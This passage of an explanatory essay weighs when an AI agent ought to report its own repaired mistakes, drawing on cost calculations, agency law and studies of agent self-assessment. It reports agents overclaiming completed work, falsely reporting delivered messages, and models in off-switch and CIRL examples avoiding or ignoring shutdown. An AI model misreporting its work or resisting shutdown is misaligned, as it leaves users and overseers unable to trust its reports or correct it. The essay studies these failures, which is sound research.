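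In the manager's case, the agent may be able to tell from the database log whether anyone edited the table after 10:00. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody did, in which case the agent could restore the backup and lose nothing. If somebody did, the chance that the edits matter rises to 60%, and merging is still the better repair. Reading the log therefore cuts the expected cost from $60 to $30, and half the time it makes the question unnecessary. If the log does show edits, the manager's answer is worth $24, which still justifies asking if she will reply in 15 minutes.

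The agent can also make the repair less destructive by saving a copy of the scrambled table before restoring the backup. It then loses no data permanently, and it can ask its question while the website runs on correct addresses. Suppose that missing edits cost $50 an hour if they matter, and that the manager replies after an hour. The expected cost is then $5 for the interruption plus 0.3 × ($60 + $50), or $38, compared with $60 for merging at once and $73 for leaving the table scrambled until she answers. This option stays the cheapest unless she takes more than about two and a half hours to reply, in which case merging at once would have been cheaper.

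Making a copy first lets the agent continue the repair while it waits for the user's answer. This fits OpenAI's general advice, which is to prefer steps that the model can easily reverse by itself to steps that the user would have to reverse. A copy wouldn't have helped at 11:00 in the original story, because the agent had already deleted the table.

### An undone edit in a scratch file

Suppose an agent deletes a line from its scratch file by mistake and then restores it. The file holds the agent's working notes, and the user never needs to open it. The agent is certain that it made the mistake, so q is 1. The probability that the repair worked is 0.999, and a remaining error would cost the manager $0.10 an hour by slightly slowing the agent down.

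The expected loss over two hours is 0.001 × $0.10 × 2, or a fiftieth of a cent, which is far too little to justify an alert. Over the rest of the week, it is still less than two cents. Reading one short line about the mistake in the closing report would take three seconds, which is worth five cents. Saying nothing is therefore the best option, as most people would expect.

The saving is only about three cents, but an agent may make dozens of such corrections in a day, and a closing report that listed them all would make anything important hard to find. Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models also say it is a fault to check in or ask questions more than necessary on simple agentic tasks. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically. An agent can still record its small corrections in a log that the manager can open if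 she wants to.

The scratch file is special because nobody relies on it. If the agent had corrected the same kind of slip in a file that a colleague's program reads every hour, r could be hundreds of times higher, and the agent might not know about the program. The agent should therefore stay silent only when it has good reason to believe that nobody else uses the file.

### A private e-mail sent to the wrong person

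Now suppose the agent emails a letter about an employee's sick leave to a customer with a similar name. It can't take the email back, so s is zero. The manager will have to write an apology whenever she finds out, and waiting makes that only slightly more awkward for her, at a loss of $2 an hour. With q at 0.95 and two hours to the closing report, her expected loss from waiting is 0.95 × $2 × 2 = $3.80. This is less than the $5 cost of interrupting her, so under the rule the agent should wait and tell her in the closing report.

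That answer is wrong because it leaves out the employee. The customer may read the letter or pass it on at any moment, and a quick request to delete it might prevent that. If the delay costs the employee $100 an hour, the expected loss from waiting rises to $193.80, and the agent should alert the manager at once. So r has to include the losses of everyone the mistake affects, even though the alert interrupts only the manager.

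A constant hourly loss still understates the urgency, because much of the harm happens when the customer opens the e-mail, which may be within minutes. If there is a 50% chance that they open it in the first half-hour, and opening it does $300 of harm, then holding the alert for half an hour costs up to 0.95 × 0.5 × $300 = $142.50. An agent that waited for a natural break in the manager's work could easily wait too long.

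The incidents collected by Wang and colleagues include similar cases. An Amazon Alexa device recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, and the couple found out only because he told them. In another case, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't. Wang and colleagues conclude that the person harmed often has no way to interact with the agent, so an alert to the user may be that person's only chance of a remedy.

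It is unclear who would set the employee's $100 figure. If the user could adjust it, as in Horvitz's systems, someone who cared little about other people's privacy could set it so low that the software would in effect ignore their privacy. Nothing in the inequality prevents this. A designer who wants to protect third parties would have to set a minimum value for their losses that users can't lower, or require an immediate alert whenever private information is disclosed by mistake.

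The agent shouldn't write to the customer itself, because a request to delete the letter can't be taken back either and could make the customer curious about a message they would otherwise have ignored. OpenAI's Model Spec lists sending e-mails among the side effects that a model should minimise, and says that a model helping a user in a difficult situation with a peer should never message the peer on its own initiative. The manager may know that the customer is a friend who would delete the letter unread, or a former colleague who would enjoy it, so the agent should tell her immediately and ask what to send.

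### When the repair is perfect

The rule gives its strangest result when nothing remains wrong. Suppose the agent copies the orders table, deletes the original by mistake, and puts the copy back a second later. It then confirms that no order arrived in between and that no customer saw an error. Here s is 1, so the expected loss from saying nothing is zero, however large r is. The rule therefore treats deleting a table of every order the company has ever taken the same as deleting a scratch file.

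*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes a related difficulty for assistants that share their users' goals. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues define interfering with a person's observations as choosing an action that leaves the person with less information than another action with the same effects and immediate rewards. They prove that an ideal assistant sometimes has to do this, for example to signal something that only it knows. They also prove that the person and the assistant always have a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's strategy as a whole doesn't interfere.

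This extends the classic result that extra information can't make a good decision-maker worse off, though it may not make her better off either. If the manager would do nothing differently after learning that the agent deleted the company's orders, the only difference between telling her and staying silent is the time she spends reading. In the four-option comparison that is 10 seconds, worth 17 cents, so the formula rates telling her 17 cents worse than staying silent.

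## How well agents notice their own mistakes

The agents in these examples always detected their mistakes, and most could estimate roughly how well the repair had worked. Tests published in 2026 suggest that real agents miss most of the mistakes that remain in their work and overrate its quality.

### Mistakes that survive the first check

*FeatureArc*, from Tencent, tests agents that build software in stages. Each stage extends the agent's own earlier code, and nobody tells the agent when it has failed the hidden tests. Ten agents attempted 73 tasks of two to ten stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent didn't notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

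All ten agents missed more than 90% of the errors, from 90.2% for Tencent's own Hunyuan 4 Preview to 99.0% for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra completed the most features but still missed 95.2% and 95.6%, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily more observant. Three language models, one of them Hunyuan, judged from the logs whether an agent had noticed an error. A researcher who labelled 60 stages without seeing the models' answers agreed with them on 56.

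The 94.9% covers only errors that remained when the agent declared a stage finished. *When to Intervene?* counted errors from the moment they occurred, in 1,259 runs of web and desktop tasks by four older models. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%), often within a few steps. In 553 cases, the log also showed that the agent had recognised the error. One agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and noticed at the next step. A wrong click changes the screen at once, whereas a faulty function can go hours without any visible effect.

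Real sessions show a similar difference. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents, including some that Baumann and colleagues had collected. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The logs showed how 1,504 of these were resolved. The agent corrected itself in 2.99% of them, and in 91.49% it needed the developer to object. For malformed commands and similar slips, which usually produce an error message, the agent corrected itself in 20.21% of the resolved episodes.

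The 2.99% figure understates how often agents correct themselves, because the sample excludes mistakes that agents fix before the developer objects. The logs run from September 2024 to April 2026 and mostly don't record which model was running, so they can't show whether newer models do better.

### Checks that stay silent

Agents can often repair failures that their own checks miss. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs to do tasks such as playing arcade games or compiling a daily report. The programs then ran without the agents, which had also written checks to detect when something was wrong. The researchers then made the programs fail by changing their environment.

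In a game where a submarine rescues divers, the agent checked that the number aboard rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check never ran and nothing raised an alarm.

Most of the tests used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-6.1-sol. Codex's checks missed 52% to 89% of failures in four of the five kinds of task, and caught all eight failures in the fifth. The researchers then called Codex back without telling it what had changed. It repaired 69 of the 77 missed failures in the submarine game, and every missed failure in two other kinds of task (37 in one and 55 in the other).

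When the researchers added one paragraph to the instructions telling Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures that new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in the submarine game and from 95% to 0% in the daily reports. But three open models given the same paragraph for the reports still missed 84% to 100% of failures, so designers can't assume that the instruction will work with another model.

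An agent's own tests are also weak evidence that a repair has worked. In *FeatureArc*, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing also passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 45.2% of those that ended with a failing test. In stages that followed a failed one, the pass rate after passing self-tests was only 24.5%. When their last test failed, agents dismissed the failure as unrelated to their work or older than it in 321 of 367 stages, but they had run the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321.

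A program that runs without errors proves even less. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from the data of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The programs below all ran and produced an answer in the required overall format:

| What the model received | Share of answers silently wrong |
|---|---|
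| The question and the name of the dataset | 64.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes | 33.3% |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 23.3% |
| Also up to three attempts, without error messages | 20.7% |

Error messages helped more programs to run, but 76.7% of all runs were exactly right with or without them. Some of the silent errors, in which a program ran but gave a wrong result, were fairly mild. With error messages, 15 of the 21 silent errors concerned the result's layout or unit. The study used one model with its extended reasoning switched off, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Still, an agent that took a clean run as proof of a correct answer would have estimated its chance of being right at nearly 100% when it was below 80%.

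### Reports of work that nobody did

Even an agent that has the relevant facts may leave them out of its report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and say how much they had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file from which the agent read no distinctive line. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

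The agent's own record listed the files it had opened, so it could have reported accurately without detecting anything further. The false claims also hid real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

Inaccurate reports also made up 22.58% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' sessions. That share grew over time, although episodes of all kinds became less frequent. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page always requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. The agent made a false report because it inferred the result from its change to the code.

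### Stated confidence

The obvious way to estimate s, the probability that a repair worked, is to ask the model. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to judge solutions to 100 difficult programming tasks:

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
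| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models err in different directions when they estimate their own performance. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores on programming tasks, with estimates in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 points. A correction designed for one model could therefore make another's estimates worse.

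A more capable agent does not necessarily admit failure more often. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, while the weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times.

A designer can use an agent's record to correct its average overconfidence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, look up 50 similar tasks on which the model stated similar confidence and calculate the share that succeeded. They average that share with a new estimate the model gives after reading the record. On agent tasks, withholding the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate among the remaining results by up to 8.7 percentage points.

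This method requires someone to grade past results, but nobody grades silent repairs. To estimate s this way, the operations manager's company would have to inspect a sample of its agent's repairs.

Correcting the average also doesn't tell the agent which repairs failed. Kaddour and colleagues could remove nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's average error by rescaling its estimates. But when they compared a successful solution with a failed one, the model had given the successful one the higher estimate only about 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After rescaling, such an agent would give almost every repair the same s, so it would alert the manager about all repairs with similar stakes or about none.

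The alert rule also selects the estimates most likely to be too high, because the agent waits only when it is very confident. A similar selection in mathematics produced large overestimates. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model choose 100 open problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates implied that it would settle 61.7% of them, but it settled 10.3%. The gap is probably smaller for database repairs, which are much easier than open problems, but a designer should still first check the repairs the agent is most confident about.

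### What a perfect reporting rule can recover

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes a year that its first check misses, and the manager could avoid a $100 loss on each if she heard about it in time. If the agent later notices 5% of them and reports every one immediately, she saves $500 out of $10,000. No reporting rule can save more, because the agent can't report the 95 mistakes it hasn't noticed. An agent that noticed 10% and reported only three-quarters of those would save her $750.

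Scheduled checks have to catch the other 95 mistakes. If the manager's checks find half of them in time, they save $4,750. Even if they find only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, they save about $1,290, more than twice as much as perfect reporting does.

The 5% ceiling assumes that the mistakes an agent notices are as harmful as those it misses. If they do five times as much harm, perfect reporting could recover about 21% of the avoidable loss. But the manager would probably have discovered large, obvious mistakes soon even without an alert.

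### When the estimates are wrong

In the catalogue example, the probability of a mistake, q, was 0.95. A remaining fault would cost $100 before the manager read the closing report, and an alert cost an extra $5. With these values, the break-even value of s was about 0.95.

Suppose the agent puts s at 0.98 when it is really 0.7. It expects to lose $1.90 by waiting, which is less than the $5 an alert costs, so it waits. The real expected loss is $28.50, or $23.50 more than the alert. If it instead puts s at 0.7 when it is really 0.98, it sends a $5 alert to prevent an expected loss of $1.90, which wastes $3.10.

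A needless alert can therefore waste at most $5, while waiting wrongly can waste up to $90. Even a small overestimate can change the decision, since the agent would send an alert at an estimate of 0.93 but wait at 0.96. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points, though about whole tasks rather than repairs.

With these figures, an error in q matters less. At s = 0.98, the expected loss is only $2 even if the agent certainly made a mistake. At s = 0.7, the agent should send an alert whenever q is above about 0.17. But q becomes important once the harm from undoing a correct change is counted too, which makes the expected loss from waiting (1 − qs) × $100:

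| | s = 0.98 | s = 0.90 | s = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| q = 0.95 | $6.90 | $14.50 | $33.50 |
| q = 0.80 | $21.60 | $28.00 | $44.00 |

Waiting is cheaper than a $5 alert only in the top left cell. Even at s = 0.98, the agent has to be about 97% sure that it made a mistake before it can wait until the closing report to mention it.

### Whether doubt should lower the threshold

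An agent that doubts its estimate of s shouldn't automatically alert the user sooner. The expected loss changes in proportion to s, so only the average value of s matters. If s is equally likely to be 0.96 or 1, the average is 0.98 and the agent should still wait, at least under the simpler formula.

But a high estimate can be too high by much more than it can be too low. An estimate of 0.98, for example, can be at most 0.02 too low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent's tests are worthless and s is really 0.5. The average then falls to 0.884 and the expected loss rises to about $11, so the agent should send an alert even though the threshold is the same as before. For a model that underrates its own work, as Opus 5 did, the correction would raise the estimate instead.

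An agent can review its work before interrupting the user. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, a model asked to judge whether solutions were correct gave 72% of the failed ones at least a 70% chance of being correct. When the model was asked to search for bugs instead, that share fell to 45%. The bug search cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, still far less than a $5 interruption. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, searching for bugs only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, which rescaling could have done without a new review.

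Lowering the threshold would cause more false reports. Cao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they told Codex to record every kind of object in the submarine game and the range of every number. The resulting monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of episodes in which nothing had changed. The checks Codex wrote after learning their purpose missed 6% of failures and raised an alarm in 10% of unchanged episodes.

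Suppose an agent's alerts had the same error rates, each alert cost $5, and five runs in 100 contained a mistake where an alert would save the manager $100. Over 100 runs, alerts from the broad monitor would cost $499 and save $500, for a gain of $1. Alerts from the narrower checks would cost $71 and save $470, for a gain of $399.

Those gains apply only if she reads every alert. If the share of alerts she reads equals the share that are correct, and each alert she ignores costs her $1, the narrower checks gain about $123 and the broad monitor loses about $95.

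The agent can often put uncertain findings in the closing report instead of sending an alert. A line there costs the manager about $0.17 of her time. If knowing about a mistake would still save her $100 at that point, the line is worth including when the chance of a mistake is above about 0.17%, while an alert is worth sending only when the chance is above 5%.

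## Reasons to tell the user when nothing is left to decide

The formula for comparing the four options gives the agent no reason to mention a perfectly repaired mistake. If it deletes the orders table and restores every order within a second, telling the manager only wastes 17 cents of her time. Many people would want to hear about it anyway. The argument for silence is short enough to check step by step:

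1. The repair is complete.
2. So the manager would decide nothing differently if she knew about the mistake.
3. So the news has no value for her.
4. Reading it takes time, so telling her leaves her worse off.

Step 1 is often false, because an agent's own tests are weak evidence that a repair worked. Even when it is true, the later steps can fail.

### Decisions about the next task

The manager may have nothing to decide about the orders table, but she will soon decide what else to give the agent and how closely to check it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent modifies a file, the user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the agent should have made the change at all. Even after a perfect repair, she might want to take away the agent's permission to delete tables.

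Suppose she plans to give the agent 20 similar tasks without reviewing its work. After hearing about the deletion, she expects its mistakes to cost her $10 per task. Reviewing each task would cost $5 and prevent that loss, so the news is worth 20 × ($10 − $5) = $100, or 600 times the cost of reading it.

This works only if hearing about one repaired mistake changes her estimate of the agent enough to make a review worthwhile. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is careless. A careless agent's mistakes would cost her an average of $19 per task and a careful agent's would cost $1, so she expects to lose $2.80 per task, and a $5 review isn't worthwhile. A careless agent would make and repair a mistake like this in 45% of runs, and a careful one in only 5%. When she hears about the deletion, the probability that the agent is careless rises to 50% and her expected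 loss rises to $10 per task.

A run without a reported mistake also tells her something, provided the agent reports every mistake it makes. The probability of carelessness then falls to 6% and her expected loss falls to $2.09, so she goes on skipping the reviews. Before the first run, the expected cost of the 20 later tasks is:

- With an agent that never reports its mistakes: 20 × $2.80 = $56.
- With an agent that always does: 0.09 × $100 for the reviews, plus 0.91 × $41.76 for the losses without them, or $47.

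The reports save her $9 on average, although 91% of the time there is nothing to report.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational person's expected utility. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931.

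Suppose someone has to choose an act a and can first observe a result e, which has probability p(e). Let U(a | e) be the expected utility of a given that result. If she chooses without looking, she has to pick one act for all the results, so the best she can get is

max over a of Σ p(e) U(a | e).

If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each result, which gives her

Σ p(e) × [max over a of U(a | e)].

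The second amount can't be smaller, because she could ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. It is larger if some possible result would make her strictly prefer a different act. For the manager, that result is news of a mistake, and the different act is reviewing the next 20 tasks.

The proof assumes that the information is free and true, that getting it doesn't affect whether the available acts succeed, and that the person maximises expected utility and updates her probabilities correctly. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

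Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) extends the result to uncertain evidence, which matters because the manager may only half believe her agent's account. However, *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. A manager has imprecise beliefs if, for example, she can only say that the chance of carelessness is between 5% and 30%.

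Reading the news isn't quite free either, but 17 cents is very little next to a possible saving of $100.

### People who abandon a good algorithm

The theorem also assumes that the manager reacts sensibly. She might instead stop using an agent that, despite its mistakes, does the work better than she could.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found this kind of reaction in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of the studies, people used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which were usually their own but in one study were someone else's. Before choosing, each participant had seen how accurate the model was, how accurate the person was, both or neither.

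People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, this effect was still statistically significant among people who had seen the model beat the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

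Such a reaction could cost the manager more than the news is worth. Suppose the agent, even without reviews, saves her $25 per task compared with doing the work by hand. She gains $100 if the news leads her to review the next 20 tasks, but loses $500 over those tasks if it leads her to drop the agent. Telling her is worthwhile only if she is more than five times as likely to add reviews as to drop the agent.

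Later research gives some reason to expect a strong reaction to the deletion of a table of live orders, which is surely an error that even non-experts could confidently recognise. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments in which people relied less on algorithms after seeing errors of this kind.

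Other results suggest that the reaction is limited or temporary. In a rock–paper–scissors experiment, Ortner found that people underused an algorithm's advice after early errors but came to rely on it more later. A meta-analysis by Li found that people's reluctance to accept AI is small and decreasing. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, 8.72% of users' comments on a factual error mentioned changing how they would use AI, as did 15.46% of comments on a hallucination. But what people write about a chatbot's error may differ from what they do after an agent deletes their data.

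Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments also had to either use the model or reject it, whereas the manager can keep the agent and check it more often. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) describes later work in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. So the message about the orders table should probably give the manager an option, such as requiring her approval before any further deletions. Adding that the agent makes fewer mistakes than a person may not help much, since many participants who rejected the model had seen for themselves that it made fewer mistakes.

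With AI chatbots, people seem more likely to trust too much. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for one of the answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, always wrong or right half the time. The researchers then measured how often it won people over in the fifth:

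| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Reliance on the chatbot started high and fell only when people saw evidence that it was wrong. An agent that silently repairs its mistakes withholds this kind of evidence. However, the researchers provided the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when an AI system reports its own error.

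*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) is closer to that situation. It compared ways to correct a social chatbot's error, and self-correction was the only one that fixed the error without making the chatbot less credible. Participants took the admission as a sign of honesty, although some did not fully regain their trust.

Fear that the manager will overreact is a poor reason for an agent to stay silent, even when the fear is justified. An agent that acted on this fear would have more reason to hide its mistakes the more of them it made, because a long list makes the manager more likely to stop using the agent. She would then never find out when she should stop using it.

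### The duty to inform

Suppose this is the agent's last task. The company has already decided to stop using AI agents from tomorrow, so nothing the manager learns can change how she uses one. If the agent should still tell her about the deletion, it must be for some reason other than helping her make a decision.

People accept such a reason when the worker is human. If a temporary employee deleted all the company's orders on his last day, restored them and left without mentioning it, the manager could reasonably complain that he had kept something from her about her own business. She wouldn't have to show that knowing would have changed what she did.

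The law treats people who act for others similarly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that she would wish to have or that bear on the agent's duties to her, unless this would breach a stronger duty to someone else. In 2005 a Texas appeals court said that a fiduciary's duty includes fully and accurately confessing their mistakes.

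According to LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, an agent's duty to inform the principal covers all material facts that affect the principal's interests. Sophia, which offers online courses, explains that the duty exists because the principal can't be everywhere at once and hires agents, who learn much that is vital to her business before she does.

None of this makes an AI agent liable. The Restatement's definition of agency requires two persons and the consent of both, and software is not a person in law. A principal who could sue a human agent for damages can't sue a program. Any legal duty to report the deletion would have to fall on a person or a company, such as the agent's developer, and it is unclear when such a duty would arise.

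The reason for the duty applies at least as well to software, because the manager can't watch the agent, and only the agent and its logs contain the facts. Designers could also adopt the legal test of whether the principal would wish to have the fact. Under that test, step 3 of the argument for silence fails, because she may wish to know something she can't use.

An expected-utility calculation can include that wish, but it weighs the wish against the value of her time. If knowing about the deletion is worth $1 to her and the reading time costs 17 cents, the agent should tell her. If her time were worth more than $360 an hour, the reading would cost more than $1 and the agent should say nothing. It would be odd for a manager's claim to know what happened to her data to depend on how much she earns.

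A duty to inform has limits too. It doesn't cover a corrected slip in the agent's scratch file, because almost nobody would wish to hear about that. Under the Restatement, a principal can also decline some information. When an agent seeks her consent to conduct that would otherwise breach its duty of loyalty, it must disclose the material facts, except those she has indicated that she already knows or doesn't wish to know. A designer could likewise let users decline to hear about repaired mistakes.

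The legal test is weak because someone has to apply it, and an agent that can misjudge which tables its user needs can also misjudge which facts she would want to know.

### When the agent is the only judge

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent designed to maximise its user's utility has a reason to let her overrule it. In the game, a robot considers an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth zero), or tell her its plan and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

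Suppose the database agent has perfectly restored the orders table and is about to go on deleting unused tables. There is an 80% chance that the manager would want it to continue, which would be worth $10 to her. There is a 20% chance that she wouldn't want an agent that has just deleted her orders to touch anything else, in which case continuing would be worth −$30. The expected values are:

- Continuing without telling her: 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $30 = $2.
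- Stopping: $0.
- Telling her and letting her decide: 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $0 = $8.

Telling her is worth $6 more than the best alternative, enough to cover a $5 interruption. The example also shows that step 2 can fail in the present, because the manager still had to decide whether the agent should carry on, even though she had nothing to decide about the orders.

In general, a human who always chooses correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Letting her decide therefore gains

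min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

over the better of acting and switching off. The first term is the average benefit from the good actions she would allow, and the second is the average loss from the bad ones she would stop. In the example they are $8 and $6.

If the agent is certain that U is positive, the second term is zero, so it gains nothing by letting her decide. The gain becomes negative if she ever makes mistakes or if asking her takes time. For example, if U is certain to be $10 and she wrongly stops the agent 5% of the time, letting her decide is worth only $9.50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

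Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value. In both, the value comes from the possibility of a different choice, and an agent that is certain, rightly or wrongly, sees none. They therefore warn that overconfident agents will be hard to correct. They also show that agents with too much doubt are less useful, because they defer when they could have helped.

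When the agent knows things that the human doesn't, uncertainty about her wishes may not be enough to make it defer to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because she might switch it off without knowing something the agent knows. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the agent defer less. The database agent is in a similar position, since it has read the log and the manager hasn't.

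All these results assume that the agent's beliefs are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when they aren't. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what she wants. The two values are equally likely, and only she knows which is correct. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's model of her, which would make the risky action look better to the agent than the safe one, whatever she wants.

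A faulty agent takes the risky action and ignores her order to shut down. This loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so she expects to lose overall whatever orders she gives.

Now suppose the programmers build the agent to obey every order to shut down, whatever its beliefs. She can order the safe action first and, if the agent takes the risky one instead, order it to shut down. She gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty agent can bypass the point where she can stop it, she expects to lose again.

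Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on a small, simple piece of code that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. A reporting rule could work the same way. A short program could read the database's own log and add a line to the closing report whenever the agent had deleted a live table. It wouldn't need to estimate whether the manager would care.

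The kind of fault Carey describes is realistic. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), which tested agents on requests to software services, found that agents often reacted to errors by distorting the user's request and then claiming success. In one case, the user asked the agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The agent changed the request and falsely reported that it had delivered the message. The examples come from two models released in 2025, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that has misunderstood the request will also misjudge whether its mistake matters to the user.

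### Fixed rules and computed thresholds

A designer can let the agent calculate whether each mistake is worth reporting, or require it to report every mistake of a certain kind. For example, a rule might require the closing report to mention any loss of live data and any action outside what the user authorised, even if the agent has fully repaired the damage.

With this rule, the manager knows what silence means. Suppose the agent makes and notices such a mistake in 10% of its runs. If it calculates that only 40% of these are worth reporting, then one in 16 of its clean reports hides a mistake. If it follows the rule 99% of the time, only about one in 900 does. (Neither figure includes mistakes that the agent never noticed.)

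A 99% rate may be realistic for a closing report. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents required to report something in their final reply did so 99.0% of the time. When they had to report during the task, they did so only 43.7% of the time for a status sentence and 57.4% for a machine report. These results come from particular prompts, and agents can also make false reports. When the researchers withdrew a tool that the agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The risk of false claims is another reason to generate some of the report's lines from logs.

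A fixed rule is also easier to audit than a computed threshold. An auditor can check whether the agent followed the rule by comparing the database log with the closing report, and a program could do this every night. With a computed threshold, the auditor would have to reconstruct what the agent believed at the time about the repair, the hourly loss and the manager's schedule, and decide whether those beliefs were reasonable.

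Errors in those beliefs do less damage under a fixed rule. Each useful line could save the manager $100 on later tasks, enough to cover the cost of her reading about 600 needless lines.

She won't read 600 lines, though, and reports can tire a reader as much as alerts can. Suppose she reads 95% of the lines in a short report but only 30% of those in a long one. Each $100 line in the long report is then worth $65 less on average. A computed threshold can adjust for this by leaving out minor items on a day with many mistakes, whereas a fixed rule has to be narrow from the start because it can't adjust.

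A narrow rule leaves gaps. A rule about deleted tables wouldn't cover an agent that emptied a table without deleting it, or one that emailed a private letter to the wrong customer. Whoever writes the rule also has to estimate what will matter to users before knowing the facts of any case. But a company can test a written rule against past incidents and correct it, which is harder to do with estimates that an agent makes afresh each time.

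### Fixed telling, flexible timing

A designer can combine the two by requiring the agent to tell the user about certain mistakes and letting it calculate only when to do so and how prominently. The closing report sets the latest time. Four of the earlier examples show what this would change:

| Mistake | If the agent calculates everything | If telling is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Orders table deleted and perfectly restored | Silence | Closing report |
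| Catalogue prices restored from old invoices | Immediate alert | Immediate alert |
| Private letter sent to the wrong customer | Immediate alert | Immediate alert |
| Line restored in a scratch file | Silence | Silence, because the rule doesn't cover scratch files |

Only the first row changes, at a cost of 17 cents. The main benefit comes when the agent wrongly believes that a case belongs in that row. Suppose the agent is certain it has fixed the catalogue prices, but such fixes work only 98% of the time. A line in the closing report then saves the manager about $158 on average compared with saying nothing.

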